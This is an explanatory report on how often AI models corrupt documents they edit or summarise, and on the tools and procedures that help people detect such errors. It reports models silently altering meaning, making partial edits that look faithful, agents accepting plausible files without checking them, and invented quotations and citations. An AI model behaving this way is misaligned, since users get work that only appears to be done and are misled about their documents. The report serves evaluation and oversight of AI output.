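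A large loss should be easy to notice if it makes the document much shorter. Missing content explained 70% to 73% of the damage for the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. The rest of the Claude models' damage was content that was still there but wrong, so the edited file could look about the right length.

Losses also slowed over time. The three leading models lost an average of 4.9 points in the first round trip, compared with the 2.8 they would have lost if they had retained a steady 98.6% per step. One reason for the slowdown is that most sets of tasks had fewer than ten different edits, so models had to repeat some, and repeating an edit does much less new damage. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 87.1 when it repeated a single edit ten times and 66.9 when the edits varied. A real project with 20 different edits might therefore lose more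 than the main results show.

### How much this says about a single request

The scores after one round trip are closer to ordinary use, since most people don't ask for 20 edits in a row without looking at the document. The leading models lost about 3% to 6% of the content in that first round trip, but a round trip is two requests, and the study didn't measure their effects separately. If both did equal harm, a single request lost about 1.6% to 2.9% of the content on average. Critical failures occurred in 6.5% to 14% of these first round trips.

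Even these figures are probably too high for fixing grammar or changing a date format, because the researchers chose edits that transform much of the document. They may be too low for other requests, because many reports and contracts are longer than the test documents. An AI judge also found that models did only part of the requested edit in about a sixth of the steps it reviewed. A partial edit is easier to undo, so it can make a model look more faithful than it would if it finished the edit.

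After the paper attracted attention, the researchers published Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human oversight and say it doesn't measure whether users get useful results. They also argue that commercial products can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialized tools. Microsoft sells such products, and the researchers give no measurements of how well these safeguards work. But their main point is fair, and they don't withdraw any results. They put the loss for strong models at 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and at less than 1% for Python.

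### Newer systems and office files

The models in the DELEGATE-52 study date from March 2026 or earlier. Tests of newer systems have mostly covered single requests, so they are more relevant to everyday editing.

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word, such as making one word bold or adding a chart under a heading. A system passed a task only if it made the right change and left certain other parts of the document unchanged. Claude Code, running Opus 5, passed 87.1% of the tasks, and the other AI systems passed between 44.5% and 66.7%. Three people who did the same tasks averaged 82.8%.

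The best system therefore failed about one task in eight, but this isn't the share of documents it corrupted, because many failures could be cases where it didn't make the requested change properly, like typing bullet characters when the user wanted a real Word list. People editing by hand also made mistakes. They passed only 69.4% of tasks that combined several edits, compared with 84.4% for Claude Code.

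Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, come closer to measuring unwanted changes because they score the requested edit and the rest of the file separately. They tested three products on 170 spreadsheet, presentation and document tasks. On the 50 easiest tasks, OpenAI's Codex made the requested change every time, but eight of its files (16%) failed the full check, all because a hidden worksheet had become visible.

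An identical fault in eight files seems more likely to come from a program than from a model's mistake in retyping. The fault might be harmless, or it might show a client a list of internal prices. Someone who checked only the cells they had asked Codex to change would miss it.

On the 70 medium tasks, Codex fully made the requested changes in 49 files, but five of these (10%) failed the full check. Another product, WorkBuddy, fully made the changes in 45 files, and eight of these (18%) failed. No product passed any of the 50 hardest tasks, which involved updating a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document together from conflicting or changing instructions.

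In one failure, WorkBuddy changed the terms of an agreement while making a small edit. It was asked to change a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, and it did so but dropped the condition that the invoice had to comply with the rules. In another file, it replaced a formula that calculated an average with its result. The spreadsheet looked right, but the average would no longer update if someone corrected the data.

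Wu and Wu used automatic checks, and no independent reviewers confirmed the results. Some checks required exact wording, so acceptable edits may have failed. The rates of 10% to 18% are therefore uncertain. Wu and Wu also counted a visible worksheet the same as a missing contract condition.

An AI system could look for such damage before returning the file, but current systems often don't look closely enough. *DocOps* (2026) reports that the most common type of failure was agents accepting a document because it looked plausible, without checking that its formulas, headings or other working parts were still intact.

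### Whether light edits change the meaning

An edit can change the meaning of a sentence slightly or substantially. Abdulhai, White and colleagues studied this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), using 86 essays about self-driving cars. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, then revised them after getting comments from an expert. The revisions gave the researchers a record of how people edit their own work without AI.

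The researchers gave the first drafts and the experts' comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Two of their five instructions asked for light editing. One of these allowed only necessary corrections, and the other asked the model to fix the grammar without changing the content.

They then used another model to turn each version into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content would have similar numbers. The students' revisions changed their essays' numbers slightly, in many different ways. The AI revisions changed them more, and mostly in the same way. The change was largest when the models had to complete or expand an essay, but it also occurred when they had to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar.

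The wording also changed more than the instructions seemed to allow. When asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronoun use by 31% to 56% and increased adjective use by 40% to 87%. The students' own revisions typically changed the use of each part of speech by less than 5%. Removing "I" and "my" from an essay makes it more formal, but it can also make a personal opinion look like a general fact.

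In one example, a student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Under the grammar instruction, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also removed "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new reason contradicts the student's view and no longer supports the conclusion. But the sentence is grammatical, so someone checking only for errors in the English could easily miss the change.

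These results have several limitations. The experts' comments often concerned the argument, so a model given those comments and told to correct only the grammar had conflicting guidance. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the comments generally made the AI revisions less extreme. The lists of numbers reflect style as well as meaning, so an essay can move a long way on the researchers' charts just by becoming more formal. All three models were smaller, cheaper versions, and stronger ones might follow the grammar-only instruction better.

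Abdulhai and colleagues say the models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count. Their study is good evidence that light editing can change what a writer meant, but only weak evidence of how often this happens. To measure the frequency, researchers could show writers each altered sentence beside the original and ask whether it still says what they meant.

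In a separate experiment, the same researchers had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Those who had an AI write much of the text said the essay was less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with it as people who had no AI. The participants were composing rather than editing, so the finding may not carry over to light edits. If it does, people's satisfaction with an edited text is little evidence that it still says what they meant.

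Letting the AI change only the faulty line can reduce the risk. *PatchWrite* (2026) compared this approach with rewriting a whole section of a research manuscript. Both fixed the original problem, but readers preferred the single-line edit in all 16 pairs when the facts had to stay the same. The comparison was small and used corrections prepared in advance, so it doesn't show how well a model would choose them. A short edit is also easier to review, especially with software that compares the two files.

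### Two court filings

In two American court cases from 2025, such errors got past professionals. In one, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers accused Anthropic of using song lyrics without permission. An Anthropic data scientist submitted written testimony that cited an article in a statistics journal. The publishers' lawyers told the judge that no such article existed.

One of Anthropic's outside lawyers said in a sworn declaration in May 2025 that she had given Claude a link to a real article and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude's citation had the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The law firm's manual citation check missed this, as well as wording errors that Claude had introduced into other citations. The court later struck part of the testimony.

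A quick check could easily have missed the mistake, because the link led to a real article in the right journal. To find the error, a reader had to compare the title and authors' names with those in the article. The lawyer had supplied only the link. If Claude didn't open it, the names weren't in the material it had, and the request was an open-ended task even though it looked like formatting.

In the second case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California Court of Appeal found in September 2025 that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer told the court that he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them, and run the text through other AI programs to check for errors. He hadn't read the edited brief before filing it. The court fined him $10,000.

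This case also included a check, but it didn't involve opening the earlier decisions to look for the quotations. The opposing lawyers apparently hadn't noticed the problem either until the court raised it. We have only the lawyer's own account of what ChatGPT added to his drafts. "Enhance" is a much looser instruction than "correct the grammar", and a system could treat it as a request for stronger legal support.

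These cases can't be used to estimate how often formatting or editing introduces an error, because nobody knows how many citations and briefs went through the same process and came out right. A hundred known failures would be a 10% rate if lawyers had used AI this way a thousand times, but 0.01% if they had used it a million times. The total number of failures is also unknown. Lawyers and judges have strong reasons to look up the citations in a disputed case, while an altered reference in an internal report may go unnoticed. Lawyers who get caught also have a reason to say they used AI only for formatting or polishing, since that sounds more careful than asking it to write the argument.

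## Which tools and procedures help people find these errors?

The most promising aids either show people the relevant part of the source or use a program to compare the output with the source exactly. In one experiment, people who saw short passages from the source checked an AI's answers faster than people who had the whole document, and about as accurately. People who saw an AI's explanation were faster still, but they probably missed more than half of the errors. Simple programs can find many unwanted changes in tables, quotations and lightly edited text, but are much less useful for summaries.

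### Source passages and AI explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 162 people in the United States. An AI had extracted five details from each of three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. Participants judged whether each of the 15 answers was correct. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and used enough of them to make 30% of the answers wrong on average.

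One group could open and search the full article as a PDF. Another saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer but not the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
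| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Chance could explain the differences in overall accuracy, but the groups made different kinds of mistakes. People who saw explanations accepted almost every answer, though 30% were wrong.

The last two rows are estimates from the rows above them. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, the detection rate is

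(share of judgments that were right − share of answers accepted + 30%) ÷ 60%.

For the explanation group, that is (80.8 − 86.5 + 30) ÷ 60, or about 41%. The researchers also found in their own analysis that this group was significantly worse at catching errors than either of the others.

If someone had 100 answers like these to check, 30 of them wrong, they would find about 22 errors in 76 minutes with the full articles, 24 in 55 minutes with passages, and 12 in 42 minutes with explanations. Using explanations instead of the full articles would save them about half an hour, but they would miss about ten more errors. These times are approximate because the researchers timed only correct judgments.

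Participants probably couldn't tell that the explanations made them worse at finding errors. All three groups reported almost the same confidence in their judgments, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. The explanation group also had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers than the other groups did.

The kind of help made little difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as a location. On answers that combined several points, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. A summary more closely resembles these combined answers, so three passages may not be enough to check one. Irons and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which retrieved passages made people faster but more likely to miss key information.

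The experiment doesn't show how many people would open the passages if they didn't have to. The researchers excluded an article if a participant never opened its PDF, or opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of its five answers. They also replaced participants who had two or more articles excluded. The 81% detection rate therefore applies to people who look at the supporting material. If people in an office opened the passages for only 40% of answers, they would catch about 32% of the errors. They might catch an even smaller share if errors were much rarer than 30%, because of the low-prevalence effect.

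### When an explanation exposes the error

Explanations don't always make people worse at finding errors. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments, with 731 participants in all, in which people chose the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

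The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") didn't help, probably because following them took too much work. People accepted fewer wrong answers when checking became much easier than solving the maze themselves, which fits the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile.

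In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a maze wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. Because the sample was so small, the true share of people who would accept at least one could still be as high as 18%. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze. The bonus in the earlier emissions experiment had no clear effect, perhaps because only the most accurate 10% of participants could win it.

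A highlighted path helps because people can see a mistake in it. If an AI wrongly says that a study took place in Canada, a fluent explanation of that answer may be quick to read and contain nothing that looks wrong. Readers still need the source to check whether it is true.

Later research mostly fits this distinction. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to wrong AI answers. Citing sources and making inconsistencies noticeable tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong ones.

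General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail worked better. A warning that a contract summarizer often omits conditions might therefore help more than a warning that it can be wrong. But many of the experiments in the review involved open-ended tasks, and few measured whether people checked anything.

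### Checks that a program can do

Errors in transformation tasks are easier to find because a program can compare the output with the source. For example, if a club treasurer asks an AI to alphabetize six expenses and rewrite the dates in a standard format, a program can check the result against the original list.

| Payee | Original date | New date | Original amount | New amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
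| Baker | 17 April | 2026-04-17 | $210 | $210 |
| Harris | 3 April | 2026-04-03 | $120 | $120 |
| Lind | 9 April | 2026-04-09 | $40 | $40 |
| Moreno | 30 April | 2026-04-30 | $95 | $85 |
| Okafor | 9 April | 2026-04-09 | $85 | $95 |
| Shah | 22 April | 2026-04-02 | $65 | $65 |

The treasurer first counts the rows and finds six in both versions. The totals also match, at $615. But the AI has swapped two amounts and changed a date.

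The treasurer can find these errors with a spreadsheet formula that looks up each payee in the original and subtracts the old amount from the new one. The result is −$10 for Moreno, +$10 for Okafor and zero for everyone else. The two differences cancel out, so the total didn't reveal them. Subtracting the dates the same way shows that Shah's date changed by 20 days.

Different errors would get past different checks:

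| Error | Row count | Total | Matching each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind's row is missing | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Baker's $210 becomes $120 | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Two amounts are swapped | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| A date changes | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| An amount was already wrong in the original | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Checking the row count and total takes a few seconds and is worth doing every time. Matching rows takes a few minutes to set up, but not much longer for 6,000 rows than for six. It needs something unique to match on, such as an invoice number, because a payee who appears twice could be matched with the wrong expense. The treasurer should also look up each original row in the new table, since a formula that starts from the new table won't find a missing row.

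A word processor's comparison feature can mark every word that has changed in an edited text. It would have marked the reversed reason in the student's essay about self-driving cars, but the student would still have had to notice that the new wording meant the opposite. That is easy when the AI has made five changes but much harder when it has made 300. If the AI has rearranged the document, the comparison may mark whole paragraphs as deleted and added, even where the words are the same.

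Whether a program finds an error also depends on what it compares. In the earlier test on office files, one AI system replaced a formula with its result. A program would have found this change by comparing the formulas, but not by comparing the displayed numbers. Comparing only the visible worksheets would also have missed the hidden ones that another system exposed.

Quotations are particularly easy to check by program. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested this with an AI tool that supplied quotations from 162 research documents to people working on scripts about climate change. A program searched for each quotation in the sources and flagged 84 of the 1,340 quotations as partial or weak matches. They examined all 84 and found that 79 were wrong. The AI had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased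 the other six.

So at least one quotation in 17 was wrong, and only five of the program's warnings were false alarms. The researchers didn't examine the quotations that passed. An exact match confirms that the words are in the source, but not that the AI used them fairly. For example, the clinic memo does contain the words "reopen online booking that afternoon", but quoting only those words leaves out the condition about the supplier's tests.

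Summaries are harder to check this way because most of their wording is meant to differ from the source. A program could list the names, dates and numbers in a summary that don't appear in the source. It would flag nothing in the clinic summary, because "Tuesday" is in the memo and the invented security upgrade includes no name or number.

It would be more useful to run the same check in the other direction and list the times and days in the memo that are missing from the summary. That list would include 7 a.m., noon, 5 p.m. and Monday, and the manager could see at once that the Monday deadline matters. But the list still wouldn't show that the condition about the supplier's tests is missing, and for a forty-page contract it might be too long to help much.

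### Links and colored underlines

Many AI tools link their statements to the source. *Traceable Text* (2024), for example, connects individual phrases in a summary to the passages behind them. It also mentions an editing tool that warns authors when an AI adds new information to their document, which would help them catch unsupported additions.

A link helps only if it leads to the right passage. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked AI answers about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents. They preferred passages chosen to account for the answer over passages from an ordinary search, which one participant complained looked "more like a search result". When the passages were missing or inadequate, participants often went back to keyword searches. The study is too small to show how much time the better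 passages save, and people's preference for them doesn't show whether they help people catch more errors.

With many sources, the way a tool arranges them also matters. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people answered ten questions about a summary and the 60 documents behind it. Each person did this three times, with different documents and a different layout each time. All three layouts included links and highlighted evidence. Participants averaged 6.33 out of 10 and took 12.25 minutes when the documents were in a plain list. When the tool arranged the documents by how they related to the summary, they averaged 8.61 and took 8.24 minutes.

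People improved most at identifying which topics the documents covered and how many documents discussed each one. These skills could help them notice omissions. In one example from the paper, a map of the sources showed that a summary had left out a science topic discussed in 26 of the 60 documents. Links alone wouldn't reveal such a gap. But the map works at the level of topics, so a missing sentence like the clinic's Monday deadline would be too small to appear on it.

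The study can't show how much the links helped, because every layout had them. The tool also labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. Participants might have been less accurate if some of those labels had been wrong.

Colored marks can show people which statements to check first. In the scriptwriting study, 26 professionals used two versions of the tool for 20 minutes each. Both versions had numbered citations that opened the source. One also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red to show how well it matched the source, and linked it to the exact passage.

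Participants hovered over citations and quotations about six times as often with the underlines (an average of 21.35 times, compared with 3.46 in the plain version), but this greatly overstates the increase in checking. The plain version recorded hovers only on numbered citations, because its quotations didn't respond to the cursor. With the underlines, 525 of the 555 hovers were on underlined quotations and only 30 were on numbered citations, compared with about 90 in the plain version.

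The average number of times people opened a source rose from 1.77 to 2.58, which could be due to chance, but visits of less than 30 seconds rose significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. People also hovered more over quotations with weak matches than over those with strong ones, so the colors seemed to direct their attention to the right places.

The researchers didn't report how many false quotations ended up in the scripts, so we don't know whether the underlines prevented errors. Participants also trusted the underlined version more. That could be a problem if they took a green line to mean that the whole statement was right, when it meant only that the quoted words matched.

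### Reading the source first

Another approach is to make people think about the source before they see the AI's output. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 34 employees of a large company. Each answered eight questions about company policies, using a policy document and an AI's draft answer. Four of the drafts were wrong.

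The researchers tested three aids. Some participants had to read the document first, some had to write their own answer first, and others saw the document with the parts most similar to the draft highlighted. Each participant had their aid for half of the questions.

None of the aids significantly reduced the harm from wrong drafts. But the study was too small to rule out a useful effect, since only about 11 people tried each aid. Participants also used text from wrong drafts only 13% of the time (about 18 answers), so the aids had few mistakes to prevent. They knew the AI might be wrong, and the instructions told them to check its drafts against the document.

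Writing an answer first didn't always protect people from the AI's errors. One participant wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw a wrong AI draft and submitted a reworded version of it. Others added the AI's text to a correct answer, even when the two conflicted. Someone answering a question about hotel bookings copied the AI's statement that employees could use the corporate card for personal travel, then added the real rule that they should use their own cards.

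Reading the source before the summary also takes time. The policy documents averaged 555 words, or a little over two minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. A 12,000-word contract would take 50 minutes. Reading first is more realistic for a short memo, or for a few important clauses that the user chooses before opening the summary.

### Planted errors

An employer can also plant errors to see whether people are paying attention. Airports do this with *threat-image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener doesn't report it, the software reveals that it was a test.

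Giving screeners more targets to find may counteract the low-prevalence effect, though the evidence is indirect. Bursts of frequent targets helped in the earlier baggage-screening experiments, but the volunteers weren't working at an airport and the bursts were separate from the main task.

Planted errors can also be used to measure how well people check. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. If they also find 12 real errors in the same documents, the documents probably contained about 15, so about three remain. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

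Draft One, a product from the police equipment company Axon, uses planted errors that are much easier to spot. The software turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), police departments can have it add obvious errors, such as a sentence about a spy network of trained squirrels. Officers can't submit the report or copy the full draft until they remove the errors.

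An officer can spot a spy squirrel without listening to the recording or looking at the transcript, so the feature tests only whether officers read the draft. A real error, such as the wrong street, could look normal. A better test would be to change a time or an address and see whether the officer corrects it. If the officer missed the change, the software would have to restore the right detail, or the test could put a false statement in a police report.

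Many departments didn't want even the easy version. Axon's chief executive said that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it," according to Stanley (2024) in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union. Axon's 2026 guide says that some organizations have turned the feature on, but it doesn't say how many and gives no evidence that the feature helps officers catch real errors.

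Until recently, police departments had no good way to measure how much officers corrected AI-drafted reports. EFF, an American digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon's Draft One didn't save its original drafts, so nobody could compare them with the final reports. Axon had also told one police department about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

Axon has since announced an option, off by default, to keep the original drafts. Departments that use it could count the changes between each draft and the final report, but they would still need the recordings to know which changes corrected errors and which errors remained.

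Departments can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft. For a 400-word draft, the lowest setting means changing 40 words, even if the draft is accurate. Moving words around counts as a change, so officers can meet the requirement without correcting anything and may introduce errors.

Draft One also has a safeguard against omissions. If the audio lacks a detail the report needs, the software leaves a marked gap for the officer to fill in, and it won't accept a report that still contains one. This doesn't help when the software fails to detect that a detail is missing. The transcript is available beside the draft. By default, however, a newly created user role can read transcripts and generate drafts but not play the recordings. Someone with only those permissions would have to rely on memory to notice errors in the transcript.

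### A second AI as checker

Asking another AI to check the output takes very little of the user's time, but the faithfulness tests discussed earlier showed that AI judges miss many errors, especially subtle ones. They may also make the same mistakes as the AI they are checking. For example, if both models use the same faulty transcript of a medical consultation, neither can detect that the speech-recognition software got the name of a drug wrong.

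Suppose an AI writes 100 summaries, 10 of them contain an error, and a second AI catches 80% of the errors, leaving two. If the second AI misreads the source in the same way as the first in four of those 10 summaries, it catches only 80% of the errors in the other six, and about five remain. A person who compared all 100 summaries with their sources and found half of the errors would also leave five. In this example, replacing the person with the second AI saves a lot of time but doesn't reduce the number of errors. If the person checked as well and still found half of the remaining errors, only two or three would be left.

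Using several AI judges helps most when they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. Voting didn't help on the difficult summaries that Tamber and colleagues used, perhaps because the models made some of the same mistakes or weaker models outvoted better ones.

Another risk is that a check biased toward approval can make people less careful, as an experiment by Irons and colleagues shows. Participants in the explanation group read that "a different AI" would check each answer. In fact, the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and it was told to justify each answer. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong anyway, but the group still caught only about 41% of the errors. An independent model told to look for mistakes would probably do better, so this is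 not a fair test of AI checkers in general.

Asking the AI for both sides might help. Irons and colleagues mention fact-checking research in which an AI gave the case for and against a claim. This approach may reduce overreliance but doesn't eliminate it.

It may be safer to have the second AI find evidence and leave the judgment to the user. The AI could quote the passage that best supports each statement in a summary, and a program could confirm that the quotation is in the source. The user would only have to decide whether the passage supports the statement. The AI would have no supporting passage to quote for the clinic's security upgrade.

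The user could look for omissions by asking the second AI to list the most important points in the source without showing it the summary. For the clinic memo, the list would probably include the warning about Monday, and the manager could see that the summary omitted it. None of the experiments above tested this procedure. It could fail if both models overlooked the same point, which seems most likely when the point is a single sentence in a long document.
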